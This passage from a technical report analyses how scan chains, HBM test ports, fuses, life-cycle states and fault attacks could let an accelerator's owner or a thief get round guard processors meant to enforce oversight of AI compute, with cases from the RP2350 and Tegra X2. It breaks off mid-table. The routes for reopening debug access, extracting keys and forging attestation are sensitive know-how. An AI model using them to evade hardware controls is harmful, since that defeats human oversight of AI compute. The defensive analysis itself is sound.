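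The compressed output is enough to detect a fault, because the tester knows the correct answer in advance. Someone trying to read unknown data gets only one equation for every four unknown bits. Compression makes the data harder to read but doesn't fully protect it, because a reader who knows three of the four bits can work out the last one. Synopsys, which sells chip-design software and ready-made circuit designs, acknowledges that lossy output compression gives engineers less detail for diagnosing faults. Many chips therefore keep an uncompressed mode, and a security review has to cover that mode too.

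### Recovering keys through scan chains

In 2004 Bo Yang, Kaijie Wu and Ramesh Karri showed that leaving a cipher engine's key register out of the scan chain does not make the key safe. They recovered the key from a hardware implementation of DES, an older encryption standard, using intermediate results that the scan chain exposed. Other researchers extended the finding to AES, on which AES-GCM is based. *ScanSAT* (2019) cites the DES paper along with later work on stream ciphers. This work concerns cipher circuits and research designs rather than AI accelerators, but it suggests that a link-encryption engine with ordinary scan chains would be at risk if an attacker could switch the accelerator into test mode while the engine held a live key.

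The simplest defence is to reset every flip-flop on entry to test mode. This erases any temporary session key and doesn't affect testing, because the tester loads fresh values anyway. A permanent key may come back, however, if the hardware reloads it from fuses after the reset. A 2014 conference paper cited in *Defense-in-Depth* (2019) presented a scan attack that works entirely in test mode, without interrupting normal operation. Designers therefore need to isolate permanent keys as well. The tutorial *High-Level Approaches to Hardware Security* (2022) describes "mirror key registers", which keep embedded keys out of the scan chain during testing. Neither measure protects data in HBM, which could keep its contents through the flip-flop reset as long as it had power and was refreshed.

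Another approach is to block access to the chains with extra gates. According to the tutorial, an attacker who reverse-engineers the die can identify the scan chain by eye and may be able to bypass the blocking logic. One such design, R-DFS, controlled the chain through "secure cells", but researchers defeated it with an attack called shift-and-leak. *On Designing Secure and Robust Scan Chain for Protecting Obfuscated Logic* (2020) proposes a replacement meant to stop this kind of leak while still letting an untrusted factory run its tests.

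Scrambling leaves the chain accessible but disguises its contents. Early designs placed inverters at fixed, secret positions along the chain. Later ones change the pattern of inversions continually, using a generator with a secret seed. *ScanSAT* broke both fixed and changing versions, and the 2022 tutorial credits it with defeating test compression too. *GF-Flush* (2021) explains why changing the pattern helps so little. The scrambling uses only XOR operations, so each output bit is a linear function of the secret. An attacker can therefore recover the secret by solving a system of linear equations whose size grows linearly with the key length. *GF-Flush* covers the case in which the attacker sees only a compressed signature.

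Much of this research comes from logic locking, which makes a chip work properly only with a secret key so that a factory can't sell extra copies. The attacker in that field has working chips and plenty of time, as does an accelerator owner trying to escape a guard processor. By 2022 attackers were clearly ahead on scrambling, and the tutorial concludes that any scheme that merely reorders the bits of a chain will be "crackable eventually". Encrypting the scan data with a real cipher, which *Defense-in-Depth* lists among the proposals of 2017, avoids the linear weakness, but then someone has to control the test keys. For a guard processor, the most dependable combination is to disable scan permanently and to erase state if scan is ever re-enabled.

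### Testing after sale

Permanently disabling test access conflicts with data-centre operators' wish to test hardware in service. As circuits age, marginal ones may begin to give wrong results intermittently. If no error check catches these, they cause silent data corruption, and a training run can incorporate the wrong numbers without stopping. Semiconductor Engineering's *Are You Ready For HBM4?* recommends testing memory in working systems as well as at the factory, because some defects pass factory tests and cause failures later.

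Built-in self-test needs the least outside access. The chip generates pseudo-random patterns, runs them through its own scan chains, and reduces the responses to a signature that it compares with the expected one. An outsider learns little more than whether the chip passed. But random patterns may not reach the required test quality on complex designs, as Semiconductor Engineering's *In-System/In-Field Testing Using High-Quality Deterministic Test Patterns* points out. The alternative is to use patterns that engineers have computed for particular faults. The chip can't generate these itself, so it needs a way to receive them.

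NVIDIA's DRIVE AGX computers for cars can test their own chips after sale. According to NVIDIA's *IST*, a microcontroller triggers the test through a dedicated signal at start-up. A test controller then takes control of the entire chip, fetches patterns from flash memory on the board, and writes the results back, all without software. The documentation covers a car computer, not a data-centre accelerator, but it shows that NVIDIA has shipped chips whose internal test access still works after sale.

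NVIDIA's *In system test of chips in functional systems*, a patent based on a 2017 filing, describes how to extend the method to a separate GPU. Test controllers, one on the main chip and one on the GPU, shut down the normal PCIe link, take over its physical lanes from the PCIe controller, and set up a private link with its own protocol. The main chip sends test patterns from flash over this link to the GPU's scan chains and memory self-test circuits. Firmware updates, including over-the-air updates, can replace the patterns. Anyone who can write to the flash could therefore choose the patterns, unless the controller checks a signature on them. The patent describes a design and does not establish that any NVIDIA accelerator uses it.

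### Test data over PCIe

The evidence for data-centre GPUs concerns MATHS ("Mechanism to Access Test-Data over High-Speed Link"). *NVIDIA MATHS* (2023) describes it as a way to test a chip's internal structure over PCIe at every stage from the wafer to the field. Sarmiento, Yilmaz and colleagues give more detail in *Addressing the Challenges for High Performance GPU Testing*. Three of them are NVIDIA engineers, and the others work for Menlo Micro, which makes switches for test equipment.

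A dedicated controller in the GPU moves data between the PCIe interface and the scan and self-test circuits. Sixteen lanes of fifth-generation PCIe carry more than 50 GB/s in both directions combined. At 25 GB/s each way, the 1.25 MB of scan data in the earlier example would take 50 microseconds to send, which is less time than the chains need to shift it out. MATHS has reduced test time by up to 90% on designs with few pins. *A Scalable & Cost Efficient Next-Gen Scan Architecture* (Mangilal, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2024) combines MATHS with streaming scan, which improves the delivery of test data around a large chip, and describes the bandwidth as "nearly unlimited".

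MATHS also works outside the factory. When a customer returns a faulty board, engineers can test the GPU on the board instead of desoldering it. Sarmiento and colleagues report that voltage and frequency measurements from in-field tests agree closely with those from factory testers, which suggests that NVIDIA has run the system on GPUs in the field. They don't identify the products or say whether a customer can start a test.

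Other companies are adopting the same idea. *High-Speed Manufacturing And In-Field Scan Test Access Via PCI Express*, by Patel, Datta and Fan, describes a Cisco chip that receives scan data over four PCIe lanes. A Synopsys circuit on the chip's ordinary internal bus converts the data into scan patterns. The circuit can also drive the chip's JTAG functions, so removing the JTAG pins from such a chip would not remove JTAG access. The paper's results come from factory testing, and it presents testing in the field as a further possibility.

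### Whether test traffic crosses the encrypted link

MATHS runs over PCIe rather than over a sideband interface, so a guard processor on the PCIe link is at least in the right place to intercept its traffic. Whether link encryption covers that traffic depends on where the test circuit joins the data path.

On the Cisco chip, test data arrives in PCIe transactions and passes through the normal PCIe controller to the internal bus. If an accelerator with this arrangement had its encryption engine in the controller, test traffic would need the same valid encryption as all other traffic, so an outsider without the session key could not send it. The guard processor would still have to block requests addressed to the test circuit. This would require a complete list of those addresses from the maker, so the accelerator could not be treated as a black box.

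In NVIDIA's patent, the test controllers take the lanes away from the PCIe controller, and so presumably from any encryption engine inside it. The guard's keys would then no longer protect data on the wires. A guard processor that decrypts and checks every message before forwarding it would reject the unfamiliar protocol. However, someone who reached the wires between the guard and the accelerator might communicate directly with the test controller. In this design, only the secure enclosure would protect those wires.

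The published accounts of MATHS don't show which arrangement it resembles. Sarmiento and colleagues mention isolation zones, secure boot software and encrypted test data, but not who holds the keys. If NVIDIA holds them, a guard processor can't inspect the test data, so it must either block all of it or trust NVIDIA. Only NVIDIA can say whether the H100's confidential mode, which turns off JTAG, also turns off MATHS.

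A scan test links the flip-flops of the circuits under test into shift registers, so those circuits cannot enforce any rules during the test. A test of the full chip would include the encryption engine and any guard processor on the same die. Such a guard would therefore need to be outside the scan chains that the accelerator's owner could activate, or the chip would have to erase the guard's keys before the scan began. A guard on a separate chip could keep working during the test.

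### The IEEE 1500 port on HBM

An HBM stack connects to the processor through an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring inside the package. JEDEC's 2015 standard specifies 212 signals for each of eight channels plus five shared ones, or 1,701 in total. Socionext, a Japanese chip company, used four stacks in a large processor for AI and high-performance computing. Synopsys' *Ensuring Testability of an Ultra Large Scale HBM-Based Multi-Die SoC* reports that each stack had 1,700 signal connections, and that the factory's test equipment couldn't access any of the 6,800. Engineers had to reach the memory through test ports.

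The port that the processor controls follows IEEE 1500, a standard for testing blocks inside a chip. The port has 15 signals and runs at up to 50 MHz. Each 12-bit instruction uses four bits to select a memory channel and eight to select an operation. The table lists the main operations in JEDEC's standard and their effect on the stored data.

| Operation | What it does | Effect on data in memory |
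|---|---|---|
| Read identity or temperature | Returns a serial number or sensor reading | None |
| Read mode registers | Returns the memory's settings | None |
| Write mode registers | Changes the settings | Data stays if refreshes continue |
| Temporary repair | Reroutes a faulty cell or connection | Partly incorrect afterwards |
| Permanent repair | Burns fuses to make the repair last | Undefined |
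| Self-test | Runs the memory's own test engine | Undefined |
| Boundary scan | Reads or sets the memory's connections | Undefined |
| 128 vendor-specific codes | Not public | Not public |

No standard operation reads out the memory cells, so the port as published would not expose model weights. The port can change some protections inside the memory, because the mode registers control features such as target row refresh, which counters "row hammer", where repeated access to one row of cells disturbs neighbouring rows. Turning off target row refresh could make the memory less reliable, but would not turn off link encryption.

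The vendor-specific codes are the main gap. If one of them exposed the cells, the port could read out a 16 GB stack in a little over five minutes. Each of the eight channels has its own serial output, and together they would carry 50 MB/s at 50 MHz.

An outsider can't normally connect to HBM's test port directly. ASSET InterTech's *How 3D stacks are being tested today* explains that HBM has the port's instruction and data registers but not JTAG's controller, so the processor die has to generate the control signals. Access therefore depends on what the accelerator's designer connected to those signals, such as JTAG or a register that firmware can write. Such indirect access is typical of packages with several dies. Semiconductor Engineering's *A Practical Approach To DFT For Large SoCs And AI Architectures* notes that many connections between dies never reach the outside, so testers have to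 reach some dies through a primary one.

The 2015 standard covers an early generation of HBM, but later generations have kept the port. *Testing and Training HBM (High Bandwidth Memory) DRAM Using IEEE 1500* (Patel, 2024), written for the design-software company Cadence, describes the same main functions up to HBM3, plus timing adjustments. According to Synopsys' *What Designers Need to Know About HBM3*, the port also gives access to the results of HBM3's internal error checks.

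### The direct access port

JEDEC defined a separate port so that the memory vendor could reach the stack without using the host processor. One of the port's 60 pins, DA28, turns it on and disables the IEEE 1500 port at the same time. The vendor decides what the other pins do, and JEDEC refers readers to the vendor's datasheet.

In the Socionext project, Socionext tested the memory through circuits in its own processor, and the memory vendor used the direct access port for fault analysis. Synopsys writes that the port lets the vendor test and diagnose the cell array after package assembly. Diagnosing a cell involves writing a value and reading it back, so the port can very probably write and read data. It is less clear whether it could read data that an accelerator had left in memory, because the vendor's test mode might overwrite the cells or interrupt their refreshes when it starts.

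The direct access port is a greater concern for a guard processor than the IEEE 1500 port because a tester connected to the direct access pins bypasses the accelerator's processor die, where secure boot, debug locks and link encryption all operate.

JEDEC provides a lock, a bit in one of the memory's mode registers that the processor can set to keep the port closed. Only removing power clears the bit; a reset or writing a zero to it does not. This protects weights well because unpowered DRAM soon loses its contents, so anyone who cuts the power to reopen the port should find little left to read, although cold slows the loss. But firmware has to set the bit again at every start, and if it doesn't, the port stays closed only as long as DA28 stays low. The processor can read the bit back through the IEEE 1500 port, so a guard processor could request evidence that the lock is on.

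### Whether the pins leave the package

JEDEC's 2015 standard is inconsistent about the wiring. According to its signal list, the direct access pins "must be routed directly to an external package I/O pin". Elsewhere, the standard lets designers bring out only a subset, or use neither test port if they tie DA28 low. For a package with up to four stacks, JEDEC suggests 20 separate pins per stack and 18 shared pins. Four stacks would then need 98 package pins instead of 240. Those 98 pins are about 2% of the 4,040 contacts on Socionext's package, so the number of pins would not force a designer to leave them out.

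Socionext's package brings the port to the outside, because Synopsys shows the test equipment connected to it after assembly. Public documents don't show whether NVIDIA's accelerators and most others do the same. Makers don't normally publish an accelerator package's full pin list, and the JEDEC standard can't show whether a particular company followed the routing rule, grounded DA28 or set the lock.

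A contact on the package may also not connect to anything beyond the module's circuit board. The OAM connector has 15 test pins without a stated function, and JEDEC's scheme would need 38 pins for even one stack, so the whole port can't reach the baseboard through those test pins. It could end at test pads on the module or at unconnected contacts under the package. Either way, an attacker would need to open the module and perhaps remove the package, which is more practical for stealing one model than for large-scale evasion.

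### Custom base dies in HBM4

JEDEC published the HBM4 standard in April 2025. StorageNewsletter's *JEDEC and Industry Leaders Collaborate to Release JESD270-4 HBM4 Standard* (2025) reports that HBM4 has a 2,048-bit interface, twice as many channels as HBM3, and bandwidth of up to 2 TB/s per stack. The most important change for test access is in the base die, the chip at the bottom of the stack. Electronic Design's *HBM4 and SPHBM4* reports that most suppliers are moving the base die from a memory manufacturing process to an advanced logic process, and that some system designers are exploring custom versions.

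A logic process allows more complex circuits. Semiconductor Engineering describes a typical base die with a memory controller, a basic test engine from the memory vendor, and direct access ports. It recommends adding a programmable self-test engine that can run different algorithms in the field, repair faults, and report the exact bank, row and column of each failure. This would help an operator find a failing memory before it corrupts results, but it could also create a new way to read data. A test engine finds faults by comparing stored bits with an expected pattern, so if someone could make it skip writing that pattern first, its list of mismatches would reveal the memory's contents. This is an inference from how such engines work, and a designer could prevent it by making every test begin with a write.

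More logic also means more scan chains. A base die with its own controller would need its own locks, because those on the processor die would not automatically cover it. The processor's side of the connection needs attention too. Synopsys' *hbm4 phy datasheet* (2026), which describes a ready-made HBM4 interface for processors, lists scan and loopback test modes and a test route to the interface's configuration registers.

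A custom base die could also help a guard processor. An accelerator company that controlled the die's design could leave out the direct access port, make the lock permanent, or encrypt data before it reached the memory cells. Public descriptions of HBM4 do not show which of these choices any company has made.

### What logic and memory tests could do

With working scan access, a tester can set a control processor's registers and the bits that hold security settings. These values disappear if the chip always resets when it leaves test mode. If it instead resumes from whatever the scan chains contain, the accelerator starts running in a state the tester chose, possibly with link encryption off. Erasing state on entry to test mode protects secrets, but only a reset on exit protects the settings, so an accelerator needs both. NVIDIA's patent includes a complete power-down after each test, which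 would provide the reset on exit.

GPUs keep programs in HBM alongside the weights, so if the direct access port can write to memory cells, an attacker could use it to change a program after the guard processor has checked it. Nobody has publicly demonstrated this on an AI accelerator.

| Access | Load code | Read out data | Disable protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan and test modes | Inferred; needs an exit from test mode without a reset | Shown for cipher keys on other chips; inferred for accelerators | Inferred; lasts beyond the test only without a reset |
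| IEEE 1500 port | No standard operation does this | Documented for settings, identity and error records, but not for memory contents | Documented for the memory's own settings, but not for link encryption |
| Direct access port | Inferred, by changing programs in HBM | Cell diagnosis documented on Socionext's chip; reading live data inferred | Inferred, if firmware keeps settings or code in HBM |

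## Fuses and life-cycle states

The locks on debug ports, scan chains and memory test ports depend on settings that must survive a loss of power and that an owner must not be able to reset. Chip makers usually keep these settings in fuses, which are bits that can change only once. Fuses therefore determine which routes into the chip, such as a JTAG port, are open, but they are not a route themselves. They also hold the keys an accelerator uses to prove its identity.

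### How a chip stores and reads a fuse

In older fuses, a current melts a thin conductor. Many newer chips use antifuses, which start as insulators and become conductors when programmed. *RP2350 Hacking Challenge* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025) describes the antifuse memory of the RP2350, a microcontroller that Raspberry Pi released in 2024. Each bit is a transistor with a very thin layer of oxide at one end. To program the bit, a circuit on the chip puts a high voltage across the oxide until it breaks down and leaves a permanent conducting path. To read the bit, the chip applies a voltage too low to damage intact oxide. Current flows only where the oxide has broken down, so a programmed bit reads as 1 and an unprogrammed bit reads as 0.

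The RP2350's memory has 4,096 rows of 24 bits. Each row can hold 16 bits of data and eight bits of error-correcting code, which gives 8 kB of data in less than a tenth of a square millimetre. That is enough for 256 keys of 32 bytes, but far too little for model weights.

A fuse memory delivers only a few bits at a time, but a debug lock needs its setting continuously. The chip therefore copies important fuses into flip-flops when it powers up, and the rest of the chip uses the copies. OpenTitan is an open design for a root of trust, similar in purpose to Caliptra. Its *Theory of Operation* points out that the security of both the fuses and the copies then matters. According to Open Se Cura, a Google project for small AI chips that reuses OpenTitan's documentation, the circuit that controls debug and test access starts in the state of a blank chip, with both kinds of access off. It switches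 to the recorded state once it has read the fuses. If something prevents the read, access should stay off.

### What an accelerator's fuses hold

The best-documented case is the H100's identity key. According to Nertney, NVIDIA burns a unique private key into the fuses of each H100, keeps the matching public key, and destroys all other copies of the private key during manufacturing. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs how the GPU uses it. Only SEC2, one of several small processors on the die, can read the identity key. The GPU derives a second key from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware, and uses this second key to sign attestation reports. The identity key signs the second key's certificate, and NVIDIA signs the identity key's certificate, so a verifier can trace a report back to NVIDIA.

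Gu and colleagues report that the H100 can store its confidential-mode setting in a rewritable memory chip, and that a change takes effect at the next reset. This suits a cloud operator who switches modes between tenants, but a guard processor that relied on confidential mode to keep JTAG off would need a more permanent setting.

Most of the evidence on other kinds of fuse comes from smaller chips. In *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) examined one of them, NVIDIA's Tegra X2, a processor for cars and embedded computers.

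| Contents | Purpose | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Private identity key | Proves which device signed a report | Documented on the H100 |
| Hashes of signing keys | Determine whose firmware or debug tokens the chip accepts | Documented in Caliptra's design; inferred for the H100 |
| Debug and test disables | Keep JTAG, scan and factory functions off | Documented on the RP2350 and Tegra X2; inferred for accelerators |
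| Life-cycle state | Selects a whole set of permitted functions | Documented in the OpenTitan and Caliptra designs |
| Rollback counter | Stops the chip from running old firmware with known flaws | The H100's threat model covers rollback; storage in fuses is inferred |
| Feature limits | Turn off cores or functions | Documented on the RP2350; inferred for accelerators |
| Patches to start-up code | Correct errors in code built into the silicon | Reported on the Tegra X2; unknown for accelerators |

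Fuses suit a rollback counter because the count should never fall. As Petrie and Aarne explain, a device with rollback protection accepts firmware only if the firmware's version number exceeds a stored value. The maker can raise that value by burning another fuse, so a counter with 64 fuses allows 64 increases.

### OpenTitan's life-cycle states

A chip needs different functions in the factory, in service and on a repair bench, so many designs record a single life-cycle state that switches a group of functions on or off together. OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* describes a complete scheme.

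| State | Processor | Debug | Scan and direct access to stored memory | Permitted next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw (blank chip) | Off | Off | Off | Test unlocked, with a token; scrap |
| Test unlocked | On | On | On | Test locked; repair; scrap; development, production or production-end, with a token |
| Test locked | Off | Off | Off | Test unlocked or production, among others, with a token; scrap |
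| Development | On | On | Off | Repair, with a token; scrap |
| Production | On | Off | Off | Repair, with a token; scrap |
| Production-end | On | Off | Off | Scrap |
| Repair | On | On | On | Scrap |
| Scrap | Off | Off | Off | None |
| Invalid | Off | Off | Off | None |

A blank chip does almost nothing until the factory supplies a token, which is the same for every device. The factory then tests the chip and stores the tokens for later transitions in the chip's fuses. It can lock the chip again before sending it to another company. Open Se Cura describes this lock as a way to transport chips safely between manufacturing stages. The hardware lets the maker install a secret identity only after another token moves the chip out of testing, so a chip stolen during testing doesn't contain one.

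Software or an outside tester can request a change of state. According to OpenTitan, the controller checks the token if the change needs one, burns the fuses, confirms the result and waits for a reboot.

The token for the repair state is unique to each device, and the chip's maker controls it. Before a chip enters that state, hardware erases everything the owner has stored in its flash memory, and the chip can never return to production afterward. The circuit that derives keys uses the life-cycle state as an input, so a chip in the repair state derives different keys from the same secrets. A technician can therefore examine every circuit without recovering the keys that the chip used in service.

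Unlike Caliptra, OpenTitan has no temporary debug unlock for production chips. Its designers considered one too dangerous because an outside debugger could take over the device without the processor detecting it. They also concluded that a safe version would need limits on both elapsed time and restarts. The lack of a temporary unlock is an advantage for a guard processor, since nobody can unlock a chip, use it and lock it again. However, the maker cannot return a chip to service after unlocking it for diagnosis.

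### When a new fuse loosens a restriction

A fuse can change only from 0 to 1, but that change can loosen restrictions as well as tighten them, because the designer decides what 1 means. Moving an OpenTitan chip from production to repair burns additional fuses and turns debug and scan back on. On the Tegra X2, fuses can hold patches to the start-up code, so burning them could change what that code checks. An unused slot for a signing-key hash would also be risky if the chip still accepted new entries after sale.

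A debug lock that depends on one fuse has a weakness whichever way the designer defines the fuse. If 1 means "debug off", a chip that misses a programming step in the factory keeps debug enabled. If 1 means "debug on", the missed step is harmless, but anyone who can burn the fuse later can enable debug.

OpenTitan avoids the problem by recording the state in many bits. A blank chip is closed, the test states open it, and production closes it again. Any combination of bits that matches no defined state turns everything off, so burning stray fuses would most likely make the chip unusable. The maker can also lock groups of fuses against further programming, according to OpenTitan's *OTP Controller Technical Specification*. The production-end state suits a guard processor best because the only state that can follow it is scrap, which is more restrictive.

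### Misuse of the repair state

An owner may not need to attack the fuses if someone will authorise the chip's move to the repair state. A company that designs its own accelerators might hold that authority itself, as it might with Caliptra's debug signatures. If the accelerator accepted requests from software, as OpenTitan does, the company could probably unlock thousands of chips over a network.

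The owner would gain full debug and scan access but lose the chip's original keys, so a guard processor that required attestation could exclude the accelerator from its cluster. The owner could still use the accelerator alone, loading code and data through JTAG at a few megabytes per second. The erasure would also need to cover more than it does in OpenTitan, including the HBM where an accelerator keeps its weights.

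NVIDIA's Tegra X2 has a comparable state. Bittner and colleagues found that its start-up code includes a failure-analysis mode, selected by fuses, in which the chip accepts a program over a serial cable and runs it with the highest privileges. The chip verifies a simple checksum, which anyone can calculate, but does not require a signature. Public documents do not show whether NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have a similar mode.

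### Chips that leave the factory open

Engineers developing firmware need chips that accept a debugger, so makers produce engineering samples and development versions. OpenTitan has a development state for this purpose. A chip in that state has debug on and can also have an identity, so a verifier must be able to distinguish it from a production chip. OpenTitan derives different keys in the two states, which lets the verifier tell them apart, but this works only if the maker does not issue production certificates for development keys.

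None of the sources reports debug-enabled samples of a data-centre accelerator in outside hands, so for accelerators this risk is inferred. A few samples would add little to a hidden training cluster. They would be more useful for practice, because what someone learned from even one open sample could help them attack thousands of locked accelerators. Bittner and colleagues used a development kit that let them run their own code on the Tegra X2's boot processor to learn how the chip responded to faults before they attacked its locked start-up code. Zonenberg and colleagues programmed known values into test chips to work out the layout of the RP2350's fuse memory.

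Petrie and Aarne also warn that someone could divert accelerators from the supply chain before a separate guard processor is in place. They argue that putting the guard on the accelerator's die would make this harder, because the factory would produce both together.

### Overriding the copied values

A correctly set fuse gives no protection if firmware or a debugger can overwrite the copy of its value held in flip-flops, which can change at any time. Scan access allows this overwriting unless the chip resets when it leaves test mode. NVIDIA's B300 flaw belongs to a class of flaws in which debug modes override hardware locks, although it is unclear from the public description whether the affected settings came from fuses.

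Some locks depend on start-up code acting at the right moment. On the Tegra X2, one register marks where the secret part of the start-up code begins. Software can move that boundary only while a secure-mode bit is set, and the bit is off by the time less trusted code runs. On the RP2350, all fuse settings are readable early in start-up, until the code applies the read locks. If the code fails to apply a lock, the fuses that lock should protect stay readable.

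OpenTitan's fuse controller repeatedly checks in the background whether the copies have changed and whether they still match the fuses. OpenTitan's *Hardware Interfaces* lists duplicated counters that protect the timing of these checks. An override shorter than the gap between checks could still escape detection. A safer design would also prevent firmware and debuggers from writing to the copies.

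### The RP2350 hacking challenge

A fault attack briefly disturbs a chip, for example through its supply voltage, so that it misreads a value or skips an instruction. Raspberry Pi built defences against such attacks into the RP2350 and invited outsiders to defeat them. The target was a 128-bit secret in the fuse memory, protected by secure boot and a read lock. According to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025), the organisers supplied a test board with easy access to the chip's power and clock.

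Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* reports the results. In August 2024, the company offered $10,000 for the first success within a month. Nobody succeeded, so it extended the deadline to the end of the year and doubled the prize. It then received four valid entries and paid the full prize for each. Hextree, which Raspberry Pi had commissioned to evaluate the defences, found a fifth weakness. All five attacks required physical access. The researchers later described them in a joint paper, also titled *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025).

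| Researchers | Means | What failed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cullen | Interrupted power to the fuse memory | The chip copied wrong values from its fuses | Disabled processor cores and debug access came back |
| Muench | Voltage fault | The start-up code skipped an instruction | Unsigned code ran |
| Courdesses | Laser fault | The signature check examined the wrong data | Unsigned firmware ran |
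| Hextree | Electromagnetic faults | The start-up code did not apply a read lock | Protected fuses became readable |
| IOActive | Ion-beam imaging of a dissected chip | The antifuses themselves showed their contents | Partial readout of the fuse memory |

Cullen's result is the most relevant to debug locks. The fuses held the correct settings throughout, but the chip used a false copy. To catch misreads, the designers had made the chip read a known value next to each critical setting, so that a disturbance would cause a mismatch. But the memory could keep returning the known value in place of the setting, which allowed debugging when read as a setting. A check value that meant "locked" would have been safer. Muench's attack exposed a different oversight. The code that accepted a restart command had protection against faults, but the code that carried it out was written on the assumption that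 its input was already safe.

The chip's glitch detectors, which halt it when they sense an abnormal voltage, were also less effective than Raspberry Pi had expected. At their highest sensitivity they caught many voltage faults, but Hextree found they missed enough for attacks to remain feasible. IOActive's *Characterizing the Raspberry Pico 2 FI Countermeasures* notes that the chip has only four detectors, and that they can miss faults confined to a part of the die away from them. Muench and colleagues add that the detectors were calibrated for the chip's normal clock, while some start-up code ran on a slower one.

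In July 2025, Raspberry Pi fixed the four fault weaknesses in a revised chip, according to its *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*. The revision did not prevent physical readout of the antifuses. Zonenberg and colleagues at the security firm IOActive estimate that a skilled attacker would need one to two weeks of preparation and then one or two days per chip. A university laboratory might charge about $200 an hour for the machine. The method currently shows only whether at least one of two paired bits is 1, which reveals the secret bit if the other bit is blank.

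The readout destroys the chip, so it can't be used to remove an accelerator from a guard processor's control. But a stolen identity key works without the original hardware. Someone who extracted an H100's key could sign false attestation reports for the destroyed device, and a guard processor might then send session keys to an impostor. Raspberry Pi suggests storing each secret bit as 01 or 10, since the current method can't be used to distinguish the two pairs. A 384-bit key would then need 768 fuses.

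### The Tegra X2 study

Four years before the RP2350 results, Bittner and colleagues showed that a fault could defeat a fuse check on NVIDIA's Tegra X2. The fuses in a shipped chip turn off its failure-analysis mode. A brief voltage fault made the start-up code behave as if the mode were on, so the chip ran the researchers' unsigned program. They read out the protected start-up code and the keys for decrypting later firmware.

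Finding the right settings took about eight hours, after which the attack usually worked in less than two seconds. A small added circuit could then repeat it at every startup. Firmware patches could not easily prevent the attack. NVIDIA reproduced the result and told Bittner and colleagues that all newer Tegra chips had countermeasures. The researchers had seen most of the usual software defences in leaked code for a revised Tegra X1, which lends some support to NVIDIA's statement.

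The protected code also appears to contain keys that NVIDIA's customers use to encrypt fuse data before sending it to a factory they do not trust. Because this code is the same on every chip, someone who reads it from one chip could undermine that protection for many others. A guard processor designer who distrusts the factory would need to give each device its own keys.

### From small chips to a large GPU

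None of these experiments targeted a data-centre accelerator, but parts of the H100 resemble the chips whose protections failed. The H100 boots through several small processors that verify firmware signatures, and it depends on secrets stored in fuses. NVIDIA's threat model for confidential mode excludes sophisticated physical attacks.

The H100 has one advantage. Gu and colleagues report that some boards have an external security chip that verifies the firmware of the GPU's first security processor. The processor's built-in start-up code verifies the same firmware again. A fault in only one check should therefore not be enough to bypass verification, although someone with the board on a bench might try to replace the external chip.

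The package's size gives limited protection. Gu and colleagues argue that opening a modern GPU package to probe its internal connections or HBM is difficult and likely to ruin the silicon. That damage matters if the attacker needs a working GPU afterwards, but a fuse readout needs only the fuse area intact. A voltage fault can act through the power supply without opening the package.

A large GPU draws much more current than a microcontroller and has several separate power supplies, so a precise voltage fault is harder to induce. The Tegra X2 also had separate supplies for its CPU, its GPU and the rest of the chip, but Bittner and colleagues still found the right one. Mistakes are much more expensive on a large GPU, because an H100 costs tens of thousands of dollars and an RP2350 costs about a dollar.

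Zonenberg (2025) considers other products highly likely to be vulnerable to the antifuse readout if they use the same family of memory and the same 40-nanometre process. The IOActive team has not tested other makers' antifuses or other processes. The H100 uses a much finer process, and NVIDIA's public documents do not identify the chip's fuse type.

The design flaws are therefore more likely to carry over than the success rates or costs. Once someone has found a working fault, using it may require little skill. Bittner and colleagues cite a commercial implant that repeated a fault attack on the Nintendo Switch, a games console with a Tegra chip. A similar implant for accelerators could help a large-scale evader as well as a thief, but the owner would have to modify every module, and inspectors could look for the added circuits.

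### Defences against faults

Redundant encoding makes it harder for a fault to turn on a disabled function. In OpenTitan, each life-cycle signal has four bits, and only the pattern 1010 means "enable"; the other 15 mean "disable". A fault that forces all four bits to 0, or all four to 1, leaves the function off. With a single bit, one of those two faults would turn it on.

Repeated checks reduce the chance that one fault will be enough, but their value depends on how often an attacker can try. If one fault in 100 gets past a signature check, two independent checks would let through one attempt in 10,000. An attacker who could restart the chip ten times a second would still get through in about 17 minutes on average. The checks may also be less independent than this assumes, since Hextree's attack needed two faults and still worked with reasonable reliability. A limit on failed starts would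 help more. For example, the chip could burn a fuse each time it detected a fault and refuse to start after a few detections.

Glitch detectors need to cover the whole die and every clock speed the start-up code uses. Bittner and colleagues describe an NVIDIA patent for circuits that monitor the voltage in other parts of the chip, so that a disturbance on one supply triggers an alarm powered by another. They recommend combining detectors with redundant software checks, because neither can stop every fault. If an alarm only restarts the chip, the attacker can try again.

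### What control of the fuses allows

Someone who controls a chip's fuses, or the copies of the fuse values that the chip uses, can sometimes load code. The Tegra X2 and RP2350 experiments both ended with unsigned code running. On an accelerator with a repair state like OpenTitan's, a valid token could allow the same without an induced fault. This last point is an inference from OpenTitan's design, and no NVIDIA document described here shows such a state on a data-centre GPU.

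Attackers can also extract secrets stored in fuses. Researchers have read keys from the Tegra X2 and protected fuse contents from the RP2350, but no public evidence shows that anyone has extracted an H100's identity key. Fuses do not hold model weights, so an attacker who wanted the weights would use a false fuse value to reopen JTAG, scan or a memory test port, and read them through that interface.

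Cullen's attack reopened debugging on an RP2350 whose fuses still recorded it as off, so an inspector who examined only the fuses would have found nothing wrong. The designer of a guard processor for an accelerator would need the accelerator's maker to disclose which life-cycle states can reopen access and who can authorise them. The designer would also need evidence of which settings are in effect on the running chip, as well as what its fuses contain.

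## SMBus, I2C and I3C management buses

Makers try to close debug ports and factory test functions before they sell an accelerator, but they have to leave the management bus open because data-centre operators use it every day to read temperatures, limit power, restart failed modules and install firmware. DMTF, an industry body that writes standards for managing computers, designs its protocols to work even when the server has no operating system running. An owner can use this route with only the administrator's password, without a fault attack or a stolen signing key.

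### Reading a temperature over two wires

Intel, which developed SMBus, describes it as a subset of I2C, an older bus from Philips. Both have one clock wire and one data wire, shared by all the chips on the bus. A controller, usually the BMC, starts each exchange by sending the seven-bit address of the target chip, and the other chips do not respond. After every eight bits, the receiver acknowledges the byte by pulling the data wire low during a ninth clock cycle.

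The table shows one reading from a simple temperature sensor, step by step. The sensor's address is 1001000, and it stores the temperature, 36.4375 °C, in register 0.

| Clock cycles | Sender | Bits | Meaning |
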